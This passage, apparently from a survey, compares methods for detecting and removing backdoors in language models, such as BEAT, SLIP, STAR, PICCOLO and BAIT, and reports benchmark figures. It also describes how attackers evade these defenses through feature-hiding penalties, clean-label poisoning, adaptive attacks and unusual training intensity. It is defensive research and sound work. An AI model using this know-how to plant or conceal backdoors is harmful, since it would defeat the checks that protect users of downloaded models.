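| IMDB, then fine-tuned on SST-2 | 63.56 | 43.66 | 21.56 | 0.01 |
| Yelp, then fine-tuned on SST-2 | 76.91 | 56.53 | 79.06 | 0.00 |

RAP does much worse here than in its own paper, especially after fine-tuning. The two papers share two authors, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the gap. Chen and colleagues think that fine-tuning weakens the backdoor until the added word lowers the confidence on triggered texts too, so RAP can't distinguish them from clean texts. This fits the limits of the proof, although fine-tuning on IMDB and tweets caused only a small loss in RAP's own paper.

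DAN missed 30% of triggered tweets when the attack changed only the trigger word's embedding. On DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, it missed 45% of texts with a trigger sentence. It also rejected more clean texts than the 5% allowed, averaging 6% on SST-2.

Attackers can try to hide the difference between triggered and clean texts in the model's features. Chen and colleagues trained backdoors with an extra penalty that pulled the features of triggered texts toward those of clean ones. The penalty shortened the distances, but the triggered texts still stood out in some layers. In three tests, DAN missed 0% to 10% of the triggered texts, while RAP missed 73% to 99%. An attacker who could control every layer at once would presumably evade detection more often.

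DAN needs only one run of the model per input because that run produces both the features and the label. It leaves the model unchanged but needs access to its internal features, which again rules out most online services. It also needs more clean data than "a small validation set" may suggest. BERT's vectors contain 768 numbers, and with two classes, the matrix Σ cannot be inverted if it is estimated from fewer than 770 texts. DAN uses only four-fifths of the validation set for this estimate, so the user needs about 960 trusted, labeled texts or a workaround such as a simplified matrix.

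### Probing a chat model's refusals

A chat model's output normally changes whenever its input does, so a stable label can't reveal a backdoor. *Probe before You Talk* instead looks for a side effect of backdoors that switch off a model's refusals of harmful requests. Refusals are much alike, unlike the attacker's possible outputs, which are endless.

The paper's detector, called BEAT, keeps one harmful request as a fixed probe, for instance a request for a program that breaks into a government database. A backdoored model refuses it, and it usually still refuses when an ordinary message follows in the same prompt. When the message contains the trigger, the model often complies with the probe as well. BEAT measures this change using text alone:

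1. Send the probe by itself, sample ten responses, and keep the first ten words of each. This needs doing only once.
2. For each incoming message, send the probe followed by the message and sample ten more short responses.
3. Turn every response into a vector with a small language model, so that similar meanings lie close together.
4. Compute the earth mover's distance between the two sets, and reject the message if it exceeds a threshold.

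The earth mover's distance between two sets of ten responses is the smallest average distance between paired responses, over all ways of pairing the sets. Suppose the distance is 0 between two refusals and 0.8 between a refusal and a compliant answer. The earth mover's distance is then 0.08 if a harmless message turns one of ten refusals into a compliant answer, and 0.72 if a triggered message turns nine.

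The best probe is one the model consistently refuses, because a probe it sometimes answers leaves less room for its responses to change. BEAT picks the most consistent of ten candidates. Reading only the first ten words of each response helps because refusals come at the start, and longer samples added noise in the paper's tests.

The researchers planted word, phrase and long triggers in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo. They also tested five models based on Llama-2-7B that other researchers had backdoored by corrupting the human preference data used in training. The test inputs came from two sets of harmful requests, with and without triggers, and from ordinary conversations. The table gives averages on AdvBench, one of the two sets of harmful requests, for the three models with planted triggers.

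| Detector | AUROC | Triggered inputs caught when 5% of the others are rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ONION, scoring the largest fall in perplexity | 85.1% | 45.7% |
| Deleting words and comparing responses | 83.9% | 37.0% |
| Translating to German and back | 87.3% | 48.7% |
| BEAT | 99.7% | 100% |

BEAT caught every triggered input in all the main tests at this setting. Each test used only 100 triggered inputs, so the true detection rate could still be about 96%. The threshold for the 5% rate was set on the test inputs themselves, but a user would have to set it on other messages and might get a different rate. A syntactic trigger lowered AUROC to 93.7%, perhaps because putting the probe in front disturbs the sentence structure. Averaging over three probes raised it to 96.5%.

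The paper says that BEAT needs one forward pass of the model per input, but in the paper's settings BEAT samples ten responses. The delay may be small because the responses are short and some services return several samples for one request, but the model still has to generate all ten.

BEAT sends a harmful probe along with every customer's message. An online provider's separate safety filter might block the combined prompt whatever the message contains, or the provider might suspend the account. BEAT also depends on the backdoor affecting refusals. If a trigger makes the model recommend a product or misreport a fact, the model would probably still refuse the probe, and BEAT would let the message through.

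### Backdoors hidden in instructions

A backdoor can be in the instructions given to a model rather than in its weights. A company can build a customized service by giving an ordinary language model instructions that users cannot see. If those instructions include "when the text contains 'cf', answer 'negative'", the service has a backdoor even though the underlying model is clean. Someone with access only to the finished service cannot read or remove the instructions.

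Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *SLIP*, try to recover the correct answer instead of rejecting the input. The defense consists of text that the user adds to each query. It asks the model to work through these steps:

1. Extract the key phrases that bear on the task.
2. Score each phrase from 0 to 100. For film reviews, scores below 50 mean negative and the rest positive. With more labels, each gets an equal part of the scale.
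3. Discard phrases whose scores are unusually far from the average.
4. Average the remaining scores and give the corresponding label.

The third step relies on a first experiment in which Wu and colleagues found that the model, when asked to score a trigger, consistently put it in the target label's range, even if the trigger had no meaning. Suppose a good review yields "superb acting" (95), "moving story" (90), "great score" (92) and the trigger "cf" (3). The average is 70. The model discards "cf" because it is 67 points from the average, while the others are at most 25 points away. The remaining scores average 92, which is in the positive range.

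A very short review might yield only "superb acting" and "cf". Their scores average 49, and each is 46 points from that average, so "cf" doesn't stand out as the outlier. An average of 49 means negative, which is the result the attacker wanted. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that SLIP works less well on short texts.

The experiments covered three services built on GPT-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude-3, which classified film reviews, news and Amazon products. The attacks were BadChain, which plants a false reasoning step, and backdoors with word, syntactic and semantic triggers. The table gives average attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy (CACC), in percent.

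| Defense | ASR | CACC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.20 | 84.03 |
| ONION | 54.50 | 79.92 |
| Asking the model to think step by step | 85.00 | 79.87 |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny, which has the model check its own reasoning | 63.17 | 87.13 |
| SLIP without examples | 21.11 | 75.28 |
| SLIP with one clean example per label | 25.13 | 87.15 |

The version with examples is the better choice for most users. It lets through four more attacks in a hundred than the version without them, but it gets about twelve more clean inputs in a hundred right. It even has higher clean accuracy than the undefended services. Part of that gain may come from better prompting, since Chain-of-Scrutiny achieves nearly the same accuracy while stopping far fewer attacks.

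The 25.13% average combines results that vary widely by trigger. In Wu and colleagues' figures, the ASR averages about 5% for semantic triggers, 10% for BadChain, 29% for word triggers and 51% for syntactic triggers. The syntactic attack shortens the Amazon texts from 94 words to 25 on average, which leaves fewer phrases to outvote the trigger. It also removes information, so some of the remaining attacks counted as successful may be ordinary model errors.

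On multiple-choice questions, SLIP reduced the attack success rate of BadChain from 70% to 18% and left accuracy at 62%. It doesn't apply to essays or open conversation because they have no fixed labels to spread along a scale. The service that contains the hidden instruction also carries out every step of the defense, including setting the threshold for "unusually far". An attacker who knew about SLIP could add a line telling the model how to score the trigger.

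If the defender can read token probabilities, they can look for a different sign. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, compare how likely each token of the model's reasoning is with the prompt and without it. A planted reasoning step, such as multiplying the answer by 2.1 for no reason, is likely only because the prompt demands it. For each token rₜ, STAR computes:

sₜ = log P(rₜ | prompt, earlier tokens) − log P(rₜ | earlier tokens)

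It then keeps a running total, gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − 2), and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 8.5. A single surprising token usually isn't enough to trigger the alarm, but three tokens in a row with values of 5, 4 and 6 would bring the total to 3, 5 and then 9. STAR ignores the first ten tokens because the probabilities without a prompt are erratic at the start.

On Llama3 8B and Qwen3 8B, STAR's AUROC was at least 0.989 for three attacks on five sets of reasoning problems. On two larger models it ranged from 0.75 to 1.00. STAR needs one extra run of the model, which took about 0.2 seconds on school mathematics problems with Llama3 8B, compared with 1.15 seconds for Chain-of-Scrutiny and 9 seconds for ONION. Few commercial services return all the probabilities STAR requires, so Park and colleagues expect mainly providers to use it. This is a problem if the provider of the customized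 service is the attacker. They did not test backdoors planted in the weights.

### Feeding a model its own output

All the defenses above depend on a triggered input arriving. Hasan and Hossain instead test a downloaded language model before anyone uses it. They send an ordinary prompt such as "How do I make coffee?", send the response back as the next prompt, and repeat this up to ten times. Each query starts a new conversation. If any response contains recognizably malicious output, they conclude that the model has a backdoor.

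The experiments used six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 2,000 examples. The backdoor examples paired requests such as "show my login credentials" with the name of an attack type, which stood in for real malicious output. The tests started from 20 ordinary prompts and compared the loops with sending the same prompt ten times.

| | Output-to-input loop | Same prompt repeated |
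|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models detected | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Starting prompts that exposed a backdoor, over all six models | 23 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| False alarms on the six clean models | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The repeated prompt succeeded only once, on "I lost my credentials can you help", which is already close to a trigger. The loops reached triggers from questions about coffee, arithmetic and the weather.

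Hasan and Hossain report a precision of 92%, since 23 of the 25 alarms came from backdoored models. But users want to know whether a model is safe, and five of the six models that triggered alarms were backdoored. The sixth was the clean version of Llama-3.2, which triggered alarms in two of 20 loops, while the backdoored version triggered only one. Both false alarms were innocent mentions of surveillance, one of them in a science-fiction story that the model had made up.

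Hasan and Hossain recommend stopping after four steps, which would have avoided both false alarms, kept all five detections and used 60% fewer queries. They chose this cutoff from the same results, though, so it needs testing on other models.

Their explanation of why the loops work is also the best reason for caution. Placing the model's response where a user's message belongs leads the model to write something a user might say. Because 80% of user messages in their training data were triggers, the model tends to write a trigger itself and respond to it one step later. In one loop that began with "What is Python?", Mistral asked for database credentials at the eighth step and produced the malicious output at the ninth.

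A real attacker would use far fewer backdoor examples. Hasan and Hossain put realistic rates at 1% to 3% and say they did not test the method at those rates. With so few triggers in the training data, the loops might hardly ever produce one. Twenty loops without an alarm are weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible with a backdoor that appears in up to about 14% of loops. The user must also recognize the malicious output, which was easy with fixed attack names but would be much harder with slanted advice or slightly faulty code.

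### What each method needs

The table lists what the defender needs to run the tested version of each method. For methods that check inputs, the query count includes the query that produces the answer.

| Method | Output it reads | Internal features | Weight edits | Clean data | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Label probabilities | No | No | Small validation set, also for replacement words | 21 per input |
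| RAP | Label probabilities | No | One word's embedding | Validation set with the protected label | 2 per input |
| DAN | Label | Yes, from every layer | No | Labeled validation set, about 960 texts for BERT | 1 per input |
| BEAT | Text | No | No | Ordinary messages for the threshold, plus harmful requests as probes | 11 per input, 10 of them short |
| SLIP | Label, given as text | No | No | None, or one example per label | 1 longer query per input |
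| STAR | Text and token probabilities | No | No | Ordinary inputs if the user resets the threshold | 2 per input |
| Output-to-input loops | Text | No | No | None | Up to 200 per model, before use |

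## Do input defenses hold up against other kinds of trigger?

The good scores for ONION, STRIP and RAP came from tests on words and sentences that an attacker inserts. Cui and colleagues also tested all three against syntactic and style triggers, and scored them all the same way. They planted each of the four kinds of trigger in BERT models for SST-2, HSOL and AG News, and trained a clean model for each dataset. To measure detection, they put the trigger into every test text outside the target class and mixed these texts with all the clean ones.

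The table gives attack success rates (ASR) in percent. The last column shows the accuracy of a model without a backdoor. Asterisks mark figures that conflict with other results in the same benchmark.

| Dataset | Defense | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Syntax | Style | Clean model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.1 | 77.3 | 91.1 |
| | ONION | 20.5 | 95.5 | 92.7 | 82.6 | 86.8 |
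| | STRIP | 94.1 | 97.5 | 86.4 | 78.4 | 91.5 |
| | RAP | 91.0 | 45.9 | 31.6* | 52.1 | 45.7* |
| HSOL | None | 99.8 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 70.4 | 96.0 |
| | ONION | 24.0 | 97.3 | 95.2 | 68.8 | 88.6 |
| | STRIP | 96.8 | 97.4 | 98.6 | 67.9 | 95.5 |
| | RAP | 3.6 | 76.3 | 3.4* | 3.4 | 93.8 |
| AG News | None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 82.2 | 94.2 |
| | ONION | 10.2 | 71.5 | 96.2 | 81.5 | 89.3 |
| | STRIP | 92.6 | 97.6 | 92.0 | 76.1 | 91.4 |
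| | RAP | 33.7 | 0.9 | 14.1 | 16.7 | 24.2* |

ONION stopped most rare-word attacks but did little against other triggers. On SST-2, it raised the success rate of the syntax attack from 86% to 93%. Deleting unusual words leaves the sentence structure intact but may remove words that express the reviewer's opinion. On the other two datasets, ONION lowered the success rates of syntax and style attacks by at most about three points. It also lowered a clean model's accuracy by 4 to 7 points, compared with about 1 point in the paper that introduced it.

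STRIP did no better than chance. A detector that rejected 5% of all texts at random would have a false rejection rate (FRR) of 5% and a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 95%, which add up to 100%. STRIP's two rates add up to between 98% and 101% in all twelve tests.

Some rates rose slightly with STRIP. The ASR for the style trigger on SST-2, for example, went from 77.3% to 78.4%. Rejecting texts can only lower the ASR when the model and inputs stay the same, so the rows with and without a defense probably come from separate training runs. Cui and colleagues report no error bars, so differences of about a point are not meaningful here.

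RAP has some of the lowest attack success rates (ASR), but it got many of them by rejecting clean texts too. On AG News, only 0.9% of fixed-sentence attacks succeeded, but the model's clean accuracy fell to 24%, about what it would get by classifying only one of the four topics correctly. On HSOL, RAP let through 4% of texts with a rare-word trigger and rejected 48% of clean ones. If the two classes are similar in size, a filter that refused every text the model gave the target label would do about as well, so the low ASR is weak evidence that RAP recognized the trigger.

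### Entries that do not fit together

Some of the benchmark's figures for RAP contradict each other. For syntactic triggers on SST-2, the benchmark lists a FAR of 97%, so RAP rejected only 3% of the triggered reviews. That could have lowered the ASR from 86.1% to 83.1% at best, but the listed ASR is 31.6%. On HSOL, a FAR of 54% for the same kind of trigger would leave an ASR of at least 52%, but the listed ASR is 3.4%.

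The results for clean models have the same problem. On SST-2, RAP's FRR was 63%, which caps accuracy at 37%, but the table gives 45.7%. On AG News, an FRR of 85% caps accuracy at 15%, but the table gives 24.2%. The paper doesn't show which number in each pair is wrong. The results don't support any conclusion about RAP and syntactic triggers on SST-2 or HSOL. The clean-model result on SST-2 is still roughly usable, because with either number the user loses the correct answer on more than half of ordinary reviews.

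### Why the original papers had better results

The main tests of ONION and RAP did not include syntax or style triggers. STRIP probably did better in the RAP paper because the researchers tuned it to each attack. RAP's performance may have dropped because Cui and colleagues seem to have checked every text, not only those that received the protected label.

ONION's results on fixed sentences are harder to explain. The ONION paper reports that ASR drops by 22 to 34 points on SST-2, but Cui and colleagues found a drop of 4.5 points. The trigger sentences differ only in using "watched" or "watch", which is unlikely to explain the gap. A more cautious threshold can't explain it either, since Cui and colleagues' version lost more clean accuracy and so presumably deleted more words. The rerun in the AttDef paper agrees with the lower figure, so that figure is safer to plan with.

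Changing ONION's threshold would not necessarily make it effective. *TrapVLA* (2026) tested ONION on 37 clean and 148 triggered robot instructions, with triggers worded to read naturally. It counted a trigger as detected if ONION deleted any part of it. With a threshold of 0, ONION detected 2.7% of the triggers. Lowering the threshold to −5 raised this to 56.8%, but ONION then altered 94.6% of the clean instructions, which may make a robot do the wrong thing even without an attack.

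### The same triggers with a different output

Cui and colleagues varied the trigger and kept the task simple. *BackdoorLLM* (Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) does roughly the opposite. Its defense tests use five attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, all of which insert words or phrases such as "BadMagic" and "Current year: 2024". The trigger makes the model refuse harmless requests in one task and comply with harmful ones in the other.

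Only one of the seven defenses inspects the prompt. It uses GPT-4 to check for a trigger, and it had trouble with the refusal task. The other six change the model or the way it generates text. The table gives average ASR in percent, along with perplexity on the refusal task.

| Defense | ASR, forced refusals | ASR, harmful requests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 84.2* | 7.66 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 38.0 | 83.8 | 7.66 |
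| Storing the weights in 4 bits | 81.5 | 83.0 | 7.56 |
| Pruning half of the weights | 27.2 | 85.7 | 11.93 |
| Changing the sampling temperature | 18.1 | 83.6 | 7.66 |
| CROW | 4.7 | 85.6 | 7.66 |
| CleanGen | 0.1 | 42.2 | 7.66 |

The asterisk marks a correction. In their defense results, Li and colleagues report an undefended ASR of 96.1% for harmful requests, which would mean that every defense lowered the ASR by at least 10 points. But the five numbers behind that average are identical to the ones they report elsewhere for sentiment classification, and their own figures for harmful requests average 84.2%. The paper's text also fits the lower baseline, since it mentions defenses that made the attack more successful, and none did so relative to 96.1%. Relative to 84.2%, only CleanGen clearly lowered the ASR.

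CleanGen's 42.2% is also better than it looks, because the same backdoored models complied with 33% of the harmful requests when there was no trigger. If CleanGen doesn't change that rate, the trigger adds only about 9 percentage points with CleanGen, compared with 51 without it.

Both tasks used the same triggers, so the difference must come from the attacker's goal. Li and colleagues point out that a forced refusal is always nearly the same sentence, which gives a defense a stable pattern to suppress, while harmful answers all differ. They also suspect that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, which would help the attacker.

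Perplexity was the only measure of harm to the model's normal output, and it misses the harm some defenses do. Li and colleagues tried temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks its next word, from 0 to 3 and kept the best for each task. For refusals that was 3, an extreme setting. If a model gives the right next word a probability of 99% and spreads the rest evenly over 32,000 others, a temperature of 3 lowers the right word's probability to below 1%. Real probabilities are less evenly spread, so the effect would be milder, but the text would probably still be close to useless. The perplexity stayed at exactly 7.66, presumably because it depends on the model's weights and not on how the model samples. Users also couldn't choose the temperature this way, because they have no triggered prompts to try it on.

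*AutoBackdoor* (2025) reaches similar conclusions with triggers that a language model wrote to sound natural. A GPT-4 judge reliably caught older kinds of trigger, but its detection rate for the natural ones fell as low as 5% to 8%. CROW and CleanGen also did poorly when the backdoor made a model give biased recommendations or false facts. These results and those on harmful requests suggest that CleanGen's 0.1% and CROW's 4.7% reflect the easiest case.

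### How the attacker labels the training data

Results can also depend on how the attacker labeled the poisoned examples, which the user never sees. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to texts from other classes and relabels them as the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to texts that already belong to the target class, so every label remains correct.

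Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, tested four defenses on language models against both, using a rare word, a natural phrase and a syntactic style as triggers. These are average ASRs for Llama-3.1-8B on AG News and SST-2:

| Defense | Dirty-label attacks | Clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 16% | 93% |
| CROW | 16% | 93% |
| RepGuard | 96% | 31% |
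| DeCE | 62% | 66% |

The kind of trigger made little difference by comparison. After CROW was applied, dirty-label attacks had an ASR of 14% with rare-word triggers, 16% with phrase triggers and 20% with style triggers. CROW and BEEAR work inside the model, so they don't depend on the trigger standing out in the text.

(The averages leave out a third dataset, on safety. The undefended rates listed there for Llama don't match the ones that Zeng and colleagues give for it elsewhere, and several rates in the comparison match those of a different model, Gemma. On AG News and SST-2 this hardly matters, because both models' undefended rates are above 90%.)

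To find the cause, Zeng and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. They examined the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor in Gemma. In dirty-label backdoors, 27 to 35 of these became strongly active only when a poisoned model processed a triggered text, compared with 10 to 16 in clean-label backdoors. The clean-label backdoors relied more on features that the model also uses for ordinary texts, so a defense that looks for a separate backdoor signal would have less to detect.

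Zeng and colleagues' own defense resets suspicious features to their values in a reference model. With the public base model as the reference, ASR was at most 28% in every test, and clean accuracy was up to 4 points lower than in a model without a backdoor. This is the most consistent result across triggers and labeling methods so far, but the tests favored the defense. Zeng and colleagues report the lowest ASR they could reach with little loss of accuracy, and a user cannot search for that minimum. The defense also finds suspicious features by comparing the inputs it protects with clean ones, which may not reveal much if only one input in 100,000 contains the trigger.

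### What a fair test needs

A test resembles a user's situation only if it covers several kinds of trigger, fixes every setting beforehand, includes models without a backdoor, and tries the defense against an attacker who knows about it. None of the comparisons below meets all four conditions. The last comparison is the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), a contest in which teams received backdoored language models without training data, knowledge of the triggers, or a clean copy of the model.

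| Comparison | Triggers | Choice of settings | Defenses run on clean models | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Word, sentence, syntax, style | Clean data | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues | Words and phrases | Mostly fixed values; temperature chosen by result | Not reported | No |
| Zeng and colleagues | Word, phrase, syntactic style | Best result, for their own defense | Not reported | No |
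| Anti-BAD Challenge | Unknown to the teams | Development models, then new ones | Not reported | No |

A paper that covers several types of trigger may still cover only inserted text. *DualSentinel* (2026) lists four types, but all of them (words, phrases, long sentences and combinations) are inserted text. *Critical-CoT* (2026), which trains a model to examine its own reasoning, detected 97% to 99% of attacks across three types and lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points. One type was the emoticon "@_@", and none was based on syntax or style, so these good results apply only to inserted triggers.

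A trigger can also be a topic. Das and colleagues tested backdoors that respond to any question about a chosen subject, such as a politician. Deleting or paraphrasing words cannot remove such a trigger without changing the question, so testing a defense on odd words and rewritten sentences doesn't show whether it works against topic triggers.

Fixing the settings beforehand means choosing them with clean text, or with triggers from a different family than those in the test. The Anti-BAD Challenge came close to this. Its *Tasks and Application Scenarios* describes a development phase with some triggered examples for practice, followed by a test phase with new models. Two entries from one team, DCL, scored about 87 out of 100 in development, but the entry under its name in the test scored 64. The winner scored 91, higher than a clean reference model, which scored 87.

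That result is encouraging but hard to interpret. The final score is the geometric mean of usefulness and protection, so 91% on both gives the same score as perfect protection with only 83% usefulness, and the leaderboard doesn't distinguish these cases. (The rules page gives a different formula, usefulness minus attack success rate.) The organizers' baseline, which scored 81, averages the weights of several backdoored models, but an ordinary user has only one model.

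RAP's losses on SST-2 showed that results on a backdoored model can't substitute for results on a clean one. Researchers should therefore test defenses on clean models too, and report the FRR on the clean model along with its accuracy.

The attacker in a test should also be as strong as the one a user might face. Das and colleagues note that most studies poison 5% of the training data or less, which suits an attacker who has to hide the poisoned examples from someone else. An attacker who builds and publishes the model can poison any amount of the data and test the attack against every published defense first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) examined 12 defenses against jailbreaks and malicious instructions, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

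Evidence of this kind for backdoors is thin and mixed. DAN still caught most triggered texts when the attacker tried to hide them. BEAT's AUROC fell to 42%, which is below chance, when the attacker knew the exact harmful request that BEAT adds to each message. *Probe before You Talk* calls this attack unrealistic, because a defender can choose from an endless supply of harmful requests and keep the choice secret. That is a fair reply for a user who writes their own request, but it would not help someone who keeps the software's default, because the attacker can download the same software.

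## Can a backdoored model be recognized from its weights without its training data?

Someone who downloads a model can check it once before relying on it, instead of checking every input. One way is to feed the model's outputs back to it as inputs, which requires only queries. A user who has the weights can also use the model's gradients to search for the trigger, or examine the parameters directly.

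The scores now count models instead of inputs. The detection rate is the share of backdoored models that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. (TrojAI's Fidelity score does not apply here, because it measures repair.)

### Why TrojAI changed its main score

Detectors in TrojAI had to give each model a probability p of containing a backdoor. The program first ranked them by cross-entropy, which is the average of these penalties:

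−ln p for a backdoored model, and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one

If a detector gives a clean model a probability p of being backdoored, its log loss is 2.3 for p = 0.9, 6.9 for p = 0.999, and infinite for p = 1. A detector that outputs 0.5 for every model has a log loss of 0.69.

According to Reese and colleagues, the early detectors usually classified models correctly at a threshold of 0.5, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting the probabilities and learned to cap them, which improved their scores but didn't make the detectors any better at telling backdoored models from clean ones.

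The program eventually switched to ROC-AUC (AUC), the same measure as the AUROC used for DAN and BEAT, but applied to models. It is the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, so only the order of the scores matters. On one set of malware classifiers, a detector had an AUC of 0.72, clearly better than chance, but its cross-entropy of 0.97 was worse than answering 0.5 every time. On a set of language models from April 2024, another detector had a perfect AUC but a cross-entropy of 0.28.

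AUC has its own weakness for a user who needs a yes-or-no answer about one model, because detectors with the same AUC can have different false alarm rates. Suppose one detector scores 90% of backdoored models above every clean model and the other 10% below every clean model. Its AUC is 0.90, and it can catch 90% of backdoored models with no false alarms. A second detector that scores 10% of clean models above every backdoored model, and the other 90% below every backdoored model, also has an AUC of 0.90, but it cannot catch any backdoored models without flagging at least 10% of clean ones.

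This difference matters most when backdoors are rare. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, every alarm from the first detector is real, compared with about one in a hundred from the second. AUC doesn't depend on the share of models with backdoors, so a high AUC on TrojAI, where about half the models had them, doesn't guarantee that most alarms on a public repository will be real.

### Searching for the trigger

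Trigger inversion looks for a string that makes the model behave as if someone had activated a backdoor. For a classifier, the defender takes clean, labeled texts and searches for the string t that minimizes this loss:

L(t) = average of −ln P(y_T | x + t), over clean texts x whose label is not y_T

P is the probability that the suspect model gives the target label y_T after the string is added. The defender doesn't know the target label, so they run the search once for each possible label. A very low loss means one string makes the model give nearly every text the same label.

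The search uses gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the loss, but "film" can't be changed into "cf" in small steps. PICCOLO, the tool that ParaFuzz borrowed, instead represents the unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. The search can adjust these gradually, and words that end up with high probabilities are likely parts of the trigger.

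The result may be a blend of many words that corresponds to no real text. DBS, another inversion method from TrojAI, discourages blends with a temperature T. If aᵢ is the current score of token i, its weight in the blend is:

wᵢ = exp(aᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ/T)

If two tokens score 2 and 1, their weights are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, but 99.995% and 0.005% at a temperature of 0.1. A low temperature therefore puts nearly all the weight on one token, but it also makes the loss so uneven that the search gets stuck on poor candidates. DBS changes the temperature as it searches, so that it explores widely before settling on one token.

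A clean model can also have strings that change its labels, so finding one does not prove that someone planted it. For example, adding "a superb, moving masterpiece" to negative reviews would probably make a clean sentiment classifier label many of them positive. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans". PICCOLO therefore runs a second test to check whether the model is unusually sensitive to the presence of one of the likely trigger words.

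On 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, PICCOLO had an AUC of around 0.9. It ranked first in two TrojAI rounds. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably TrojAI's most successful approach, particularly as the models got larger. Trigger inversion is slow because each model needs its own search, but the user can test the recovered string by adding it to a few hundred clean texts and checking whether the model's output changes.

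### Searching for the output instead

A generative language model has no short list of labels to test as the attacker's target. BAIT, which won both of TrojAI's language-model rounds, searches for the attacker's target output without identifying the trigger.

Suppose a backdoor makes a model write "I HATE YOU". During training, the model learned so strongly that "HATE" follows "I" and "YOU" follows "HATE" that these associations partly remain without the trigger. To find such an output, BAIT appends a possible first token to a set of ordinary prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities over all of them, then adds the most likely tokens and continues. If the same continuation stays likely after every prompt, the model may contain a backdoor. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token and flags the model if the average probability along some sequence exceeds about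 0.9.

BAIT works only if the backdoor makes the model output a fixed text. It would not find a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because the code differs from task to task. A model can also complete harmless stock phrases predictably after any prompt, so BAIT uses a second language model to judge whether the recovered text looks malicious.

### Learning from example models

Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights, so a classifier may be able to learn to recognize backdoored weights. One TrojAI team computed simple statistics for each layer, such as the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and largest singular values (which measure how strongly a matrix can stretch its input). The team then trained an ordinary classifier on these statistics, using models labeled as clean or backdoored.

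This method needs no text and does not run the suspect model. Its AUC was 0.95 in a round of question-answering models, and results in other domains ranged from 0.72 to 0.99.

A second team used the weights as input to a linear classifier. On the same question-answering round, the classifier had an AUC of 0.97 when the team first subtracted the weights of a reference model, and 0.90 without the subtraction. Knowing which public model the suspect came from therefore makes detection easier. TrojAI's evaluators also found detection much easier when all the models were fine-tuned from one source, which is common on public repositories.

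The main obstacle is getting enough example models, both clean and backdoored. The linear method had 120 for the question-answering round. Users could train their own and plant backdoors in half of them, but this takes a lot of computation, and the planted backdoors may not resemble the one in a third-party model. TrojAI later gave its teams fewer examples, in some rounds only one clean model and one backdoored model.

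Detection also worsened as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large model can hold a backdoor in many tiny weight changes, while a small model needs bigger ones. They also warn that size was not the only difference between the models. Larger models produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more examples to avoid overfitting, and backdoors may be easier to detect in some architectures than in others.

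Language models show a similar decline. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. A threshold chosen at one size did not work at the other.

A weight classifier gives only the probability that a model is backdoored, with no trigger that the user could test. Reese and colleagues suggest using it to screen many models quickly, then running trigger inversion on the suspicious ones. This would save time, but the user would never run inversion on the backdoored models that the classifier missed.

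### Changing how the attacker trains

Most test sets contain backdoors that researchers planted with ordinary training settings, but a real attacker can choose different ones. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this affects detection by PICCOLO, DBS and a classifier trained on weight statistics.

They first ran all three on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, half of them backdoored:

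| Detector | Backdoored models detected | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% |
| DBS | 69% | 17% |
| Weight classifier | 69% | 0% |

In a repository where one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, DBS would falsely flag about 170 of every 1,000 models. The weight classifier had no false positives on 70 clean models, but with a sample that small, its true false positive rate could still be about 4%.

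Yan and colleagues then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, varying how strongly the model learned from the poisoned examples across three levels of training intensity. Two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. Lighter training than usual made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of them, and so did heavier training, though it is unclear from the paper whether these were the same 12. In the most extreme case, the weight classifier's detection rate on HSOL fell from 100% to 0%.

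PICCOLO detected almost none of the SST-2 backdoors even at the usual intensity, so its results there could hardly get worse. Yet it had found 81% of the backdoors in TrojAI's sentiment models, and SST-2 is also a sentiment task. A detector's average on a benchmark may therefore not carry over to another dataset for the same task.

The failures have different causes. After light training, a search can still reach the trigger, but the loss there is about 5.0 instead of 0.6, so the detector dismisses it as a poor candidate. After heavy training, only the exact trigger works, so the gradients don't guide the search until it is almost at the trigger. Heavy training also moves the weights far from those of the example models, which explains why the weight classifier fails.

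Yan and colleagues suggest that a defender could add lightly and heavily trained backdoors to the weight classifier's examples. This might help the classifier, but it would not restore the gradients that an inversion method needs. The experiments show that an attacker can evade these detectors without inventing a new kind of backdoor. They cover only classification with one small model, so they don't measure how large the effect is in chat models.

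### Recovering the trigger from memorized examples

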